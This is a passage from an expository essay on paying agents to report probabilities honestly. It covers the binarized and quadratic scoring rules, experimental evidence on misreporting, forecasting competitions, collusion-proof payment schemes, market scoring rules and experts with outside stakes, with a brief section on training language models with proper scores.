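*Ambiguity aversion* is harder to deal with, because an ambiguity-averse agent may not have a single probability to report. Suppose the analyst thinks the chance of success is between 0.6 and 0.9 and judges each report by the worst case in that range. Under the quadratic rule he reports 0.6. If the range were 0.4 to 0.9, he would report 0.5. He would make the same reports under the binarized rule, which removes only the effect of his attitude to money. Inverting his utility function doesn't help either.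 Hossain and Okui note that their guarantee holds only if the agent's beliefs obey the laws of probability.

Offerman and colleagues measure the leftover distortion. After the correction, a report of 0.6 means the analyst treats the project like a gamble with a known 60% chance of success. The investor can infer how he would act, but not that his best guess is 0.6.

### Risk aversion and the reason to work

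One would expect a risk-averse analyst to need a larger reward for doing research. Liu and Saona find that he may need a smaller one. Their example is the 75% test under the zero-one rule, where research raises the analyst's chance of winning 100 from one half to three quarters. Their formula for the acquisition incentive, with money in hundreds, is

(1/θ) log[2(1 + e^(−θ)) / (1 + 3e^(−θ))].

| Risk aversion θ | Value of the reward when idle | Value after research | Acquisition incentive |
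|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (neutral) | 50 | 75 | 25 |
| log 2 ≈ 0.69 | 41.5 | 67.8 | 26.3 |
| 2 | 28.3 | 52.3 | 24.0 |
| 5 | 13.7 | 27.3 | 13.6 |

The incentive first rises because research reduces the analyst's risk as well as raising his average payment. An even chance of 100 is riskier than a three-in-four chance, so a mildly risk-averse analyst marks down the gamble he faces without research more than the one he faces with it. As θ grows without limit, he comes to care only about the worst outcome. He might still get nothing after doing the research, so the values of both gambles fall towards zero, and so does the incentive.

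Risk aversion also changes which reward gives the strongest incentive. For two outcomes, Liu and Saona find that the best concave curve is an upside-down V with its peak at the prior. Its payments depend only on the prior and θ. At a prior of 0.5, this is the reward in the table. At a prior of 0.9 and θ = log 2, the analyst chooses between two options. The first pays 100 if the project succeeds and nothing if it fails. The second pays 84.8 if the project succeeds and 100 if it fails, so it works like insurance against failure, with a premium of 15.2 that he pays only if the project succeeds.

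If the investor simply converts the risk-neutral rule from the last section, the risk-averse analyst chooses between 8.2 after a success and 100 after a failure. The 75% test is then worth 3.8 to him, compared with 6.7 under the insurance version. The test would be worth 5 to a risk-neutral analyst under the unconverted form of either version, because the two differ only by a fixed sum after a success. The risk-averse analyst gains more from research that tells him when to insure.

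Even the best rule leaves the investor worse off than if she could watch the analyst work. Whitmeyer and Zhang showed that large enough penalties could eliminate this loss when the analyst is risk-neutral. Liu and Saona report that Whitmeyer and Zhang found no such solution for a risk-averse analyst, since the investor can give him a reason to learn only by exposing him to risk.

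## Do agents report honestly when they are paid this way?

People might not report honestly even when honesty provably pays best. To check, an experimenter has to know what each person believes, and beliefs are private. Experimenters usually solve this by telling participants the probability of an event and then asking them to report it. Anyone who reports a different number has either misunderstood the task or chosen to misreport.

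### Asking for a number the student already knows

Danz and colleagues ran an experiment of this kind with undergraduates in Pittsburgh. A random draw selected a red or a blue urn, and each student learned the chance that it was red, which was 20%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 80%. The student then reported a probability of red on a slider, and the binarized rule converted the report into a chance of winning $8. Each student did this ten times. The instructions told all of them that their most accurate guess would give them the best chance of winning.

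In the main version, the students could also see the numbers behind this advice. As they moved the slider, the screen showed their chance of winning if the urn was red and their chance if it was blue. Even so, 41.5% of reports were false, meaning that they differed from the probability on the screen. Only 15% of the students reported correctly in all ten rounds. The false reports missed by 17 percentage points on average, which is too much to be accidental.

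Danz and colleagues then varied what the students knew about the payments, with about 60 students in each version:

| What the students knew | False reports, all priors | False reports, prior of 0.5 | False reports, other priors |
|---|---|---|---|
| The advice and the chances of winning | 41.5% | 24.6% | 52.8% |
| The same, plus a calculator | 32.5% | 21.6% | 39.8% |
| The advice and a description of the rule in words | 24.5% | 19.6% | 27.8% |
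| Only the advice that accuracy pays | 21.7% | 23.7% | 20.3% |

About a fifth of reports were false even when the students had only the advice, so some of the errors had nothing to do with the payoffs. But at priors other than 0.5, giving students the payoff numbers more than doubled the rate of false reports, even though the numbers confirmed that the advice was right.

The verbal description said the computer would draw two random numbers between 0 and 1. A student would win if the urn was red and the report r was above the smaller number, or if the urn was blue and r was below the larger one. This is the binarized rule, because the smaller number is below r with probability 1 − (1 − r)² and the larger is above r with probability 1 − r². A student could have worked out every payoff from the description, but Danz and colleagues doubt that many understood the incentives.

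Withholding the numbers from an analyst may not keep him honest if he works for the investor repeatedly, because he will see what his reports earn him. Another 60 students began with only the advice and learned after each round what chance of winning their reports had given them. The share of their reports that were false rose from 21.7% in the first two rounds to 34.2% in the last two.

### Why reports drift towards the middle

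Most of the extra false reports were too close to 0.5. At priors other than 0.5, 28.3% of all reports moved towards the middle when the students saw the payoff numbers, compared with 5.8% when they had only the advice. A student who knows that red has an 80% chance faces these payoffs:

| Report | Chance of winning if red | Chance of winning if blue | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 100% | 0% | 80% |
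| 0.9 | 99% | 19% | 83% |
| 0.8 (honest) | 96% | 36% | 84% |
| 0.7 | 91% | 51% | 83% |
| 0.6 | 84% | 64% | 80% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 75% | 75% |

Reporting 0.7 instead of 0.8 lowers the overall chance of winning the $8 prize only from 84% to 83%, an expected loss of 8 cents. Each report had only a one-in-fifteen chance of counting for payment, so the expected loss was about half a cent per report.

As with the quadratic rule, then, a small lie barely lowers the expected payment, so a student who wants a decent chance of winning whichever urn it is gives up little to get one. One student kept choosing 50% at first because "you get a 75 percent chance of getting the $8 anyways".

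Other students may have failed to combine the two chances into one. The calculator did this for them by taking their belief and showing the overall chance of winning for every possible report. With it, false reports at priors other than 0.5 fell by 13 percentage points and no longer leaned towards the middle. But this is less than half of the 32.5-point gap between the first and last rows of the earlier table, so trouble with the arithmetic seems to be only part of the explanation. Ordinary risk aversion probably doesn't explain the rest, because students who avoided risk in a separate test were no more likely to misreport.

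Danz and colleagues also tested the payoffs without asking about beliefs. They offered 162 participants a choice of eleven pairs of lottery tickets, with the same chances of winning as reports of 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. Each pair had a red ticket and a blue one, and participants knew the chance that the red one would count. When that chance was 20%, half chose a pair too close to the middle and another fifth chose one too close to the nearest extreme, so at most 30% chose the best pair. When the chance was 30%, at most 43% did. Nobody had told these participants which pair was best, so the test shows only whether people find the best option unaided.

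The drift misleads a principal who takes the reports at face value. Danz and colleagues estimate that reports moved about 29% of the way to 0.5 when the prior was 0.2 or 0.8, and about 15% of the way when it was 0.3 or 0.7. At those rates, a probability of 0.8 would be reported as about 0.71 on average, and 0.7 as about 0.67. Two projects with these probabilities would appear to differ by about 4 percentage points instead of 10.

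It can also change the conclusion of a study. In 2007, Muriel Niederle and Lise Vesterlund found that men entered competitions more often than women who performed equally well, partly because the men were more confident of winning. Danz and colleagues repeated the study with 142 students and the binarized rule. Among students who had only the advice, men put their chance of coming first 15 percentage points higher than women who performed equally well, which reproduced the original finding. Among students who saw the payoff numbers, the gap was 4 points and statistically indistinguishable from zero. It shrank because men's reports were further from the middle without the numbers, which left more room for them to move toward it.

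### How far the result holds up

Agyeah, Samad and Drujano-Ochoa (2025), in *Replication Report of "Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility"*, reanalysed the original data and confirmed the bias towards the centre. This checks the statistics, but it doesn't show whether other people would behave the same way. Lehmann (2025), in *Replication*, registered a new experiment with questions about the UK National Lottery, but recruited only 8 of the 140 participants he hoped to find at a conference.

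The strongest counter-evidence comes from Healy and Kagel's *Testing Elicitation Mechanisms via Team Chat*. Participants answered some questions alone and others in pairs. Each pair had to agree on an answer by typing messages, which recorded what people believed and whether they planned to report something else. One easy question concerned a jar in which 12 of 20 marbles were red. Under the binarized rule, 96.6% of individuals and all of the pairs correctly reported 60%. For a fair coin, the figures were 84.8% and 93.1%. Participants who had no payoff information did about equally well.

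The messages contained little scheming. Under the binarized rule, 8 of the 61 pairs moved away from a belief they had stated, and 16 tried out different reports to see what each would pay. They mostly did this on hard questions, when they didn't know the answer. One pair settled on 100 because that report displayed the highest chance of winning.

These findings conflict with the Pittsburgh ones less than they seem to. The easy probability questions had true answers of 0.5 and 0.6, which leave little or no room to drift towards the middle, while the Pittsburgh students did worst at 0.2, 0.3, 0.7 and 0.8. Another difference is that Healy and Kagel's participants typed in a number, while the Pittsburgh students clicked on a slider, which makes it harder to enter an exact figure. Healy and Kagel also reran the comparison online, with about 100 people in each version, and concluded that the results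 depend on the interface. But the slider can't fully explain the Pittsburgh results, since the students there who had only the advice used one as well.

Healy and Kagel also tried a rule that rewards lying, which is our closeness reward from the start, paid in chances of a prize. A participant who reports r wins with probability r if the event happens and 1 − r if it doesn't. For the jar, an honest report of 60% gives a 52% chance of winning, and a report of 100% gives a 60% chance. Honesty therefore lowers the chance of winning by 8 percentage points, far more than the one point a student in Pittsburgh lost by reporting 0.7 instead of 0.8. Even so, 89.8% of individuals reported 60%. Of the six who didn't, only two reported 100%. Every pair reported 60%.

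People who report honestly under a proper rule aren't necessarily doing so because of the rule. Many of them seem to answer the question they are asked, as McCarthy suspected people would, unless the payoffs distract them. This is reassuring for experiments with students and marbles, but less so for an analyst with something to gain from a high number, because none of these participants had any outside reason to lie.

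### Paid reports and unpaid ones

There is also evidence for the binarized rule. When Hossain and Okui introduced it, they compared it with the quadratic rule on events of known probability and found that reports were closer to the truth under the binarized rule. The same people answered under both rules, so experience with one might have affected their answers under the other. Erkal, Gangadharan and Koh (2020), in *Replication*, gave each person only one rule and got the same result.

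This shows that the binarized rule can beat the quadratic one, but not that it makes people honest. Danz and colleagues also tested the quadratic rule, and showing participants the payoff numbers again increased false reports, from 25.6% to 39.2% at priors other than 0.5.

The evidence is mixed on whether either rule is better than simply asking. Danz and colleagues cite earlier studies in which proper rules outperformed improper ones, and paid reports outperformed unpaid ones. One of those studies, Trautmann and van de Kuilen's *Belief elicitation* (2015), compared unpaid answers with five paid methods in a two-player game. The paid reports better predicted what the participants themselves went on to do. But the unpaid reports were just as accurate, and their probabilities for all the outcomes came just as close to adding up to 1. A review by Charness, Gneezy and Rasocha, *Experimental methods*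 (2021), also concludes that unpaid questions seem to do about as well as the complicated paid methods.

The most recent comparison is less favourable to the binarized rule. In *A Horserace of Methods for Eliciting Induced Beliefs Online*, Banko-Ferran, Burdea and Woon (2026) gave online participants known probabilities and asked them to report those probabilities. One group was paid under the binarized rule, another under a random-number scheme like Karni's, and the rest got no reward for accuracy. Errors were systematically larger under the binarized rule than with no reward for accuracy. The random-number scheme also reduced accuracy, though by less. Participants who were good with probabilities made smaller errors than others under the random-number scheme, but did no better than others under the binarized rule.

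In their review *Evaluating Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2024) conclude that the most popular schemes for paying people to report their beliefs discourage truthful reports. I think this is right about schemes that show detailed payoffs to people with no motive to lie. An unpaid question starts with a large advantage there, because payment isn't needed to overcome a temptation to lie. The investor's case for paying is stronger when the analyst has a reason to shade his report, and experiments with marbles don't test that situation.

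### Simpler questions

Danz and colleagues suggest asking for less precision in return for clearer incentives. Our investor, who pays 90 for the chance of getting 100 back, needs to know only whether the analyst's belief is above 0.9. She could let him choose between a prize if the project succeeds and a 90% chance of the same prize. If he believes 0.8, the wrong choice costs him 10 percentage points. Under the binarized rule, reporting 0.9 instead of 0.8 would cost him 1. (If he believes 0.89, the wrong choice also costs him only 1 point, but then the investor doesn't lose much by it either.)

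Healy and Kagel recommend a longer version of this choice, called a *price list*. The analyst sees 100 rows. In each row he chooses between getting the prize if the project succeeds and getting it with a stated probability, which is 1% in the first row, 2% in the second, and so on. The row at which he switches to the stated probability is his report, and a random draw decides which row counts. As in Karni's scheme, an honest report always gets him the option he prefers. He can see this just by comparing two options at a time, without combining chances across outcomes as the binarized rule requires.

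The price list is easier to understand, but it gives even weaker incentives to report accurately. Someone whose belief is 0.8 but who switches at 70 chooses wrongly in ten of the hundred rows. Each wrong choice lowers the chance of winning in that row by about 5 percentage points on average, so the overall chance falls by about half a point. Healy and Kagel found that the two methods performed about equally well. They advise explaining the price list in the instructions, keeping the details off the screen where people make their choices, and telling people that the truth maximises their expected earnings.

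### Does the payment buy effort?

The other half of the theory is that a reward for accuracy makes the agent work harder. Few experiments have tested this. Most belief experiments give participants all the information they will get, so any extra effort can show up only as more time or care.

The Pittsburgh experiment has some evidence about how carefully the students reasoned. After the first report in each round, they saw the colours of two balls drawn at random from the selected urn, one at a time, and revised their report after each. Finding the right answer now took a calculation, which hardly anyone got exactly right. Among students who saw the payoff numbers, 33% of the revised reports were more than 15 percentage points off, compared with 25% to 28% in most other versions. Seeing what accuracy would earn them didn't improve their reasoning. But the prize was $8 in every version, so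 the experiment didn't test whether a larger prize would have.

Burdea and Woon (2021), in *Online Belief Elicitation Methods*, found that people on a flat fee finished fastest and were equally accurate on average, though they more often answered exactly 50%. Some of those who did may not have bothered to think, as we would expect with a flat fee. In a later comparison by Banko-Ferran and colleagues, people took longer under both paid schemes and found them harder, but their reports were no more accurate. Much of the extra time probably went into understanding the payment. Some of the effort may have been useful, though. *Do We Need Complex Incentives for Belief Elicitation Online?*, 190researchblog's summary of that study, reports that people who found the random-number scheme harder often thought more and became more accurate, but that the binarized rule had no such effect.

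To test directly whether a proper score gets people to find out more, an experimenter could offer participants our 75% test at various prices and vary the payment scale. Under the quadratic rule at a scale of 100, a risk-neutral participant should buy the test at any price below 6.25, and doubling the scale should raise this limit to 12.5. None of the experiments above does this. They provide very little evidence on this question, though they provide a good deal on whether people pass on what they already know.

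### Training a system on a score

Some researchers use proper scores to train language models. Damani and colleagues do this in *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025), where a model answers a question and also states a probability, r, that its answer is right. The reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, minus the squared gap between r and that number. If the answer has probability q of being right, the average reward is

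q² − (r − q)².

The second term is the usual penalty for stating a probability other than q. The first term grows with q, so the reward is also higher for answers that are more likely to be right.

The logarithmic rule wouldn't combine with the bonus for a right answer in the same way, because an agent could earn more from a deliberate mistake than from an honest attempt that is unlikely to be right. If we add the natural logarithm of the probability the agent gave to the actual outcome, an answer with a one-in-five chance of being right earns about −0.3 on average, even when the agent reports r honestly. An answer that is certainly wrong, with a stated probability of 0, earns exactly 0.

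A student or an analyst who is paid for accuracy reads the payoffs, thinks about them and chooses a report. In training, an algorithm scores each answer and adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring responses more likely. The model therefore doesn't have to understand the rule or want the reward. Difficulty in combining two chances of winning needn't matter either, because the algorithm works with the scores themselves.

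Researchers can check calibration by comparing a model's stated probabilities with how often its answers are right. Good calibration after training shows that training produced reports that match the outcomes, at least on questions like those they checked. It doesn't show that the model would choose the honest report if someone described a scoring rule to it and let it choose.

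## What if agents compete for a prize or pool their pay?

Few organisations outside the laboratory pay forecasters according to a proper score. Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions*, point out that most organisations instead run competitions that rank forecasters by score and reward only those at the top. This breaks premise 3, because a forecaster's reward now depends on how the others do.

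### Only the best score wins

Suppose two analysts, Anna and Ben, assess the project, and the investor gives a single prize to whoever has the higher quadratic score. Anna believes 0.8 and expects Ben to report 0.9. If she reports 0.8, she beats him only when the project fails, which she thinks has a 20% chance. If she reports 0.95, she beats him whenever it succeeds, so her chance of winning rises to 80%. The exaggeration lowers her expected score by 2.25 points out of 100, but she cares only about whether her score beats Ben's.

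Ben can reason the same way, and they both end up reporting 1. Neither gains by reporting less, since a lower report would win only after a failure. Both tell the investor that success is certain, which is also what she heard when she paid for closeness.

With more entrants, some will predict the outcome they think unlikely. If ten analysts all believe 0.8 and all report 1, they always tie, and each has a 10% chance of the prize if the investor breaks ties at random. One of them could switch to 0 and win alone whenever the project fails, which is 20% of the time. Once eight analysts report 1 and two report 0, each has a 10% chance and would lower it by switching, so none of them switches. The average report is still 0.8, but the investor can't infer what any one analyst believes from that analyst's report.

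Real competitors do think about their rivals. Andrew Landgraf won a 2017 contest on Kaggle, a platform for machine-learning competitions, to predict the results of a US college basketball tournament. He told Kaggle that he had modelled the other entrants' likely submissions as well as the games, then searched for the entry most likely to win a prize.

Even a little rivalry can lead a forecaster to exaggerate. *Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters* (Lichtendahl and Winkler, 2007) studies forecasters who receive a proper score but also care about beating someone else. Suppose Anna believes an event is 80% likely, Ben reports 0.9, and Anna gets her quadratic score plus a bonus if it is higher than Ben's. Reporting slightly more than 0.9 lowers her expected score by about 1 point but raises her chance of the bonus from 20% to 80%. A bonus of 2 points is therefore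 enough to make exaggerating worthwhile, though it is small compared with the 84 points she expects from an honest report.

Lichtendahl and Winkler find that such forecasters typically exaggerate towards 0 or 1, so people whose beliefs are well calibrated look overconfident. They also show how a decision maker can correct the reports for this exaggeration. But, like the correction for risk aversion, this one fails if different beliefs lead to the same report, as when Anna and Ben both say 1.

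### Forecasters who want to look talented

Many professional forecasters compete for reputation, which is not awarded by an explicit formula. *The strategy of professional forecasting* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2006) shows that wanting to look well informed can instead pull forecasts towards the existing consensus.

Suppose the investor wants a forecast of next year's earnings. Everyone starts with an estimate of 100, and a forecaster privately sees a signal that is as reliable as that estimate. If the signal is 140, his honest forecast is 120, halfway between the two. Clients later see the actual earnings and judge his talent by how close they infer his signal was.

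If they expect him to be honest, they will infer from a forecast of 120 that his signal was 140. But he expects earnings of 120, so he would rather they thought his signal was 120. He therefore reports 110, as an honest forecaster with a signal of 120 would.

The clients can't correct for this by inferring 140 from 110, because he would then want to shade his forecast again. Ottaviani and Sørensen prove that no equilibrium reveals his signal in full. He can still credibly say something vaguer, such as whether it was above or below 100. If earnings have a standard deviation of 40, a client who hears "above" should expect earnings of about 122.6. The client's typical error is then about 33, compared with 28 under honest forecasts and 40 with no forecast.

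The trouble comes from clients who use everything they know after the event. If they could commit in advance to judging him only by the size of his error, the honest forecast would be his best one. Our investor makes this kind of commitment when she announces the scoring rule before the analyst reports. (The argument also assumes that he knows no more about his talent than the clients do. A forecaster who knows he is good has a reason to exaggerate, since good forecasters' honest forecasts stray further from 100.)

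Ottaviani and Sørensen then consider a contest with a very large number of entrants, where the closest forecast wins. Honest forecasts cluster around 100, so a winner far from 100 shares the prize with fewer people. Reporting slightly above 120 therefore leaves our forecaster with fewer close rivals, while hardly changing the chance of being right. In equilibrium, everyone puts a weight of about 0.62 on their signal instead of 0.5, and our forecaster reports 124.7.

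This does less damage than a forecaster guarding his reputation does. An investor who knows the weight can work back from 124.7 to the signal of 140, but nobody can recover the information lost when a forecaster protects his reputation. Ottaviani and Sørensen cite evidence that high forecasts tend to turn out too high, which fits the contest better. In practice both motives are probably present, along with plain bias. *Forecasters’ Objectives and Strategies* (Marinovic, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2011) combines all three in one model.

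### A lottery for the prize

Witkowski and colleagues prove that the investor can't fix the single prize by choosing a better score if the winner follows with certainty from the reports and outcomes. Once Ben has reported, Anna's report can only determine whether she wins after a success and whether she wins after a failure. That allows at most four combinations, but she could hold infinitely many beliefs, so different reports must often give her the same chance of winning.

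Their remedy is to let chance pick the winner, with odds that depend on the scores. For a competition over several events, it works as follows:

1. Every forecaster reports a probability for every event.
2. Once the outcomes are known, the organiser uses a strictly proper rule to give each forecaster a score between 0 and 1 on each event.
3. On each event, each of the n forecasters starts with a 1/n chance of winning. The organiser adds 1/n times the difference between the forecaster's score and the average score of the others.
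4. A random draw with these chances picks a winner for each event.
5. The prize goes to whoever has won the most events, and the organiser breaks ties at random.

The adjustment in step 3 comes from Kilgour and Gerchak's *Elicitation of Probabilities Using Competitive Scoring Rules* (2004), which pays each forecaster their own score minus the average score of the others. The forecasters' chances of winning are never negative and always add up to 1. Anna's report affects only her own score, so she maximises her chance of winning an event by maximising her expected score. If Ben reports 0.9, she has a 50.5% chance of winning if she honestly reports 0.8 and a 49.4% chance if she reports 0.95. As under the binarized rule, her attitude to risk doesn't matter.

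If each score were divided by the total of all the scores, forecasters would shift their reports towards the less likely outcome. The total depends on the outcome, and a point of score would be worth more if the less likely one occurred.

With a single event, honesty is strictly the best policy whatever a forecaster believes about the others, even if she thinks they know more than she does. With several events, Witkowski and colleagues need her to regard the events as unrelated. Neither the outcome of one event nor anyone's report on it may change what she believes about another. (The top score must also be slightly below 1, so that everyone always has some chance.)

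If the events are related, the organiser can draw one of them at random and award the whole prize by that event's lottery. Honesty is then strictly best again, but with n forecasters, none can have more than a 2/n chance of winning. With 100 forecasters, the best one would win at most 2% of the time.

When the outcomes are independent, the probability that the full procedure picks the most accurate forecaster approaches 1 as events accumulate, but it can do so slowly. Suppose an analyst who runs our 75% test on every project competes against an idle one who always reports 0.5. Their average scores are 0.8125 and 0.75, so the diligent analyst wins each lottery with a probability of only 53%. His chance of winning the prize is about 73% after 100 projects and about 98% after 1,000. If both analysts still reported honestly, comparing their total scores would pick him more than 99% of the time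 after 100 projects.

So the organiser gets honest reports but a noisier choice of winner. For two forecasters and one event, Witkowski and colleagues show that, under mild technical conditions, no truthful competition picks the better forecaster more often than this one. Adding events doesn't help if the same thing decides them all. If a hundred projects succeed or fail with the interest rate, the organiser learns little more about who is the better forecaster from all of them than from one.

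### A sure profit from disagreement

The investor can avoid rivalry by paying Anna and Ben their own quadratic scores, but then they may do better by cooperating. Suppose Anna believes 0.4 and Ben believes 0.8. They could agree to report the average:

| Reports | Joint pay if the project succeeds | Joint pay if it fails |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 and 0.8 (honest) | 64 + 96 = 160 | 84 + 36 = 120 |
| 0.6 and 0.6 | 84 + 84 = 168 | 64 + 64 = 128 |

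Together they gain 8 whatever happens. If Anna gives Ben 16 after a success and he gives her 24 after a failure, each of them ends up 4 better off in either case. Neither has to take any risk or change their mind about the project.

Chun and Shachter (2012) call this *arbitrage* in *Strictly Proper Mechanisms with Cooperating Players*. Under the quadratic rule, the gain is 100 times the sum of the squared distances between each belief and the average belief, so tripling those distances makes the gain nine times as large.

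Chun and Shachter prove that every smooth, strictly proper rule for a two-outcome event has the same weakness. In the earlier picture of the bowl, Anna's and Ben's honest reports each give a supporting line. The average of these two lines has a slope between theirs, and some report between Anna's and Ben's has a supporting line with exactly that slope. This new line touches the bowl at a point where the average line is below it. The two are parallel, so the new line is higher by the same amount after a success as after a failure. If both analysts make that report instead of their honest ones, together they gain the same sum either way.

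Anna and Ben don't have to know each other. A website owner who knows nothing about the project could collect their forecasts, promise each of them the usual payment for an honest report, submit 0.6 twice and keep the 8.

The investor loses more than the 8. She sees two analysts who agree, so she may be too confident in the figure and not ask a third. She also can't give more weight to the analyst she trusts more, or learn over time which of them is better. She loses information unless she wanted only the plain average.

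Paying the analysts relative to each other shifts the cost of collusion to the analysts who aren't part of it. Under Kilgour and Gerchak's scheme, the payments add up to zero, so a group that includes everyone can't gain. But if Anna and Ben are two of four analysts, they still gain about 5.3 from the other two by averaging their reports. The prize lottery has a similar problem, since two entrants could average their reports and agree to split the prize.

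### Rules that remove the sure profit

With two analysts, the investor can pay each their own score minus the other's. Each still does strictly best by reporting honestly, and their joint pay is always zero, so they can't gain by coordinating their reports. With three or more, she also has to prevent every smaller group from gaining this way. Chun and Shachter doubted that any strictly proper scheme could do this.

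Freeman, Pennock and colleagues (2020), in *Preventing Arbitrage from Collusion When Eliciting Probabilities*, found a payment rule that prevents colluding agents from profiting through arbitrage, as long as all reports stay a fixed distance away from 0 and 1. However, with five agents and reports between 0.1 and 0.9, the payments may reach about 10¹³. The principal can scale them down, but then agents whose reports average about 0.5 receive almost nothing whatever they each report, so they have little reason to be accurate.

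Freeman and colleagues also looked at rules that are proper but not strictly so. If each agent's pay depends only on their own report, a rule is safe from arbitrage only if it offers at most two pairs of payments, as the zero-one rule does. The investor who wanted one table of payments to suit every risk-averse analyst faced much the same limit. To give agents some reason to be exact, Freeman and colleagues add a payment to everyone based on the median report. Honesty is then never worse than a lie, but that payment penalises a lie only if the lie changes the median.

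Neyman and Roughgarden (2021) settled the question in *Strictly Proper Contract Functions Can Be Arbitrage-Free*. With m analysts, each receives their own quadratic score minus (m − 1)² times the score of the others' average report. A further term handles special cases involving reports of 0. The analyst's own report doesn't affect the deduction, so the rule is strictly proper.

Suppose a third analyst joins Anna and Ben and reports 0.5. Each analyst's deduction is now four times the score that the average of the other two reports would earn. If Anna and Ben are honest, their joint pay is −470 after a success and −430 after a failure. If both report 0.6, their joint pay is the same, because their total deductions rise by exactly as much as their total scores. Only the average of their two reports affects their joint pay, and any change in that average lowers the pay after one of the two outcomes.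 The investor can add a fixed sum to make the payments positive.

The drawback is that everyone profits when their colleagues are wrong. With ten analysts, the multiplier is 81, so each analyst's pay depends far more on the others' mistakes than on the analyst's own accuracy, and I wouldn't expect them to share data.

The rule also prevents only sure profits. Suppose all three analysts believe 0.5. If they are honest, each receives −225. If they all report 1, each receives −300 after a success and 0 after a failure, which averages −150. Each therefore expects to gain 75 by agreeing to misreport. Neyman and Roughgarden asked whether any strictly proper rule could prevent this as well.

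Edwards (2024), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Mechanisms Without Expected Arbitrage*, claims that a scoring mechanism can reward honest reports without giving colluders an expected gain. The principal pairs the analysts at random and pays each of them their score minus their partner's. But the proof covers only colluders who are paired with each other, and it assumes they can't share their winnings. If Anna and Ben are two of four analysts, they have a one-in-three chance of being paired with each other, in which case averaging their reports gains them nothing. Otherwise both are paired with outsiders, and averaging gains them the usual 8. Averaging never leaves them worse off and gains them about 5.3 on average, so the question still looks open to me.

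### Paying for improvements

Under the *market scoring rule*, which the economist Robin Hanson proposed in 2003, agents report one after another. Each agent sees the latest report, replaces it with a new one, and receives the new report's score minus the old one's. An agent who makes the forecast worse loses money on average.

Suppose the investor starts the report at the prior of 0.5, and Anna and Ben each run an independent 75% test. Anna's test is favourable, so she moves the report to 0.75. She gains 18.75 if the project succeeds and loses 31.25 if it fails, for an average gain of 6.25, which is the acquisition incentive we found for a lone analyst. If Ben's test is also favourable, he combines it with her report and moves to 0.9. If it is unfavourable, the two results cancel out and he moves back to 0.5.

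Each of them reports only once, and the score of the previous report is already fixed, so honesty is strictly best. The scheme is also cheap. Every score in the middle is paid once and deducted once, so the investor pays only the last score minus the first. Starting from 0.5, that is at most 25, however many analysts take part. (Colluders can still profit in some circumstances. Chun and Shachter show this for a coalition whose members each follow an outsider, provided the outsiders don't react to what the coalition reports.)

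The proof of honesty fails if Anna can report again after Ben. Her first report affects his, which she will then be paid to improve. Whether she should exploit this depends on how their information is related.

When both have tested the same project, Ben's result partly repeats hers, so hers is worth less once he has spoken. Compare this with a project that needs both a permit and funding, each of which has an independent 50% chance of coming through. Anna alone knows about the permit, Ben alone knows about the funding, and the investor opens at 0.25. Suppose Anna knows that the permit has been refused. If Ben reports once and takes her first report at face value, she can expect the following total pay:

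| Anna's plan | Two tests, hers favourable | Permit and funding, permit refused |
|---|---|---|
| Report honestly at once | 6.25 | 6.25 |
| Wait until Ben has reported | 3.75 | 12.5 |
| Report as if she had the opposite information, then correct it | −2.75 | 31.25 |

Anna should report honestly and at once in the example with two tests, but she does better to wait in the one with the permit and the funding. Half the time Ben has the funding and raises the report to 0.5, and she then earns 25 by lowering it to 0.

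She earns even more by bluffing. She first reports 0.5, as if the permit had come through, which costs her 18.75. If Ben has the funding, he concludes that success is certain and reports 1, and she collects 100 by correcting him. This happens half the time, so she gains 31.25 on average.

The bluff depends on Ben believing her. If he knows she will have another turn, he should give her first report less weight, but then he will also make less use of it when it is honest.

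## What if the agent cares about the decision or can affect the outcome?

So far the analyst has earned nothing from his report except what the investor pays for it. But an analyst known for optimism may attract more clients, and one whose firm would manage the investment wants the investor to go ahead. Such outside rewards violate premise 3, just as a contest for a prize does.

### A stake outside the score

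Suppose optimism brings the analyst business, so a report of r earns him 20r in addition to the quadratic payment 100[1 − (r − x)²]. Overstating his belief q reduces his expected payment by 100(r − q)². This loss is tiny for small overstatements, while each added hundredth earns him 0.2 in business, so he does best by reporting r = q + 0.1. If his belief is 0.75, he reports 0.85, which lowers his expected quadratic payment by 1 and earns him 2 more in business.

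An investor who knows about the 20r can subtract 0.1 from every report. (This fails near the top, because analysts with beliefs of 0.9 or more all report 1.)

A stake distorts reports more when it depends on a threshold. Suppose the investor must pay 80 for a chance of getting 100 back, so she invests if the report is at least 0.8. The analyst earns a commission of 4 if she invests. Raising his report from his belief q to 0.8 costs him 100(0.8 − q)², which is less than 4 if q is above 0.6. Every analyst with a belief between 0.6 and 0.8 therefore reports 0.8, and the investor can't tell them apart. If the belief is just above 0.6, she loses nearly 20 on average by investing.

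In both cases, the damage depends on how large the score is relative to the stake:

| Payment scale | Overstatement when optimism earns 20r | Beliefs reported as 0.8 when that earns 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 0.6 to 0.8 |
| 400 | 0.025 | 0.7 to 0.8 |
| 10,000 | 0.001 | 0.78 to 0.8 |

Raising the payments shrinks the threshold problem only slowly, because the expected loss from a lie grows with the square of its size. Quadrupling the payments only halves the range of beliefs that the analyst misreports. No finite increase removes the problem, since an analyst whose belief is just below 0.8 loses almost nothing by reporting 0.8.

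### Compensation that cancels the stake

The investor could cancel the stake instead of trying to outweigh it. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (Boutilier, 2011) gives the example of a mayor who will hold a ceremony in the park or in a banquet hall, depending on the forecast. The forecaster is related to the hall's owner, so he has a reason to overstate the chance of rain. The mayor should pay him a proper score minus whatever he gains from her decision. His total income is then the proper score, and he maximises it by reporting honestly.

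Our investor would deduct 4 from the analyst's pay whenever she invests. If he received the commission only after a success, she would deduct it only then. Boutilier proves that a payment makes honesty the expert's best choice exactly when it equals a proper score minus his stake in the decision taken. The investor doesn't have to reveal in advance which reports would lead her to invest, as long as she promises to deduct the analyst's stake in whatever she decides and he can check the decision afterwards.

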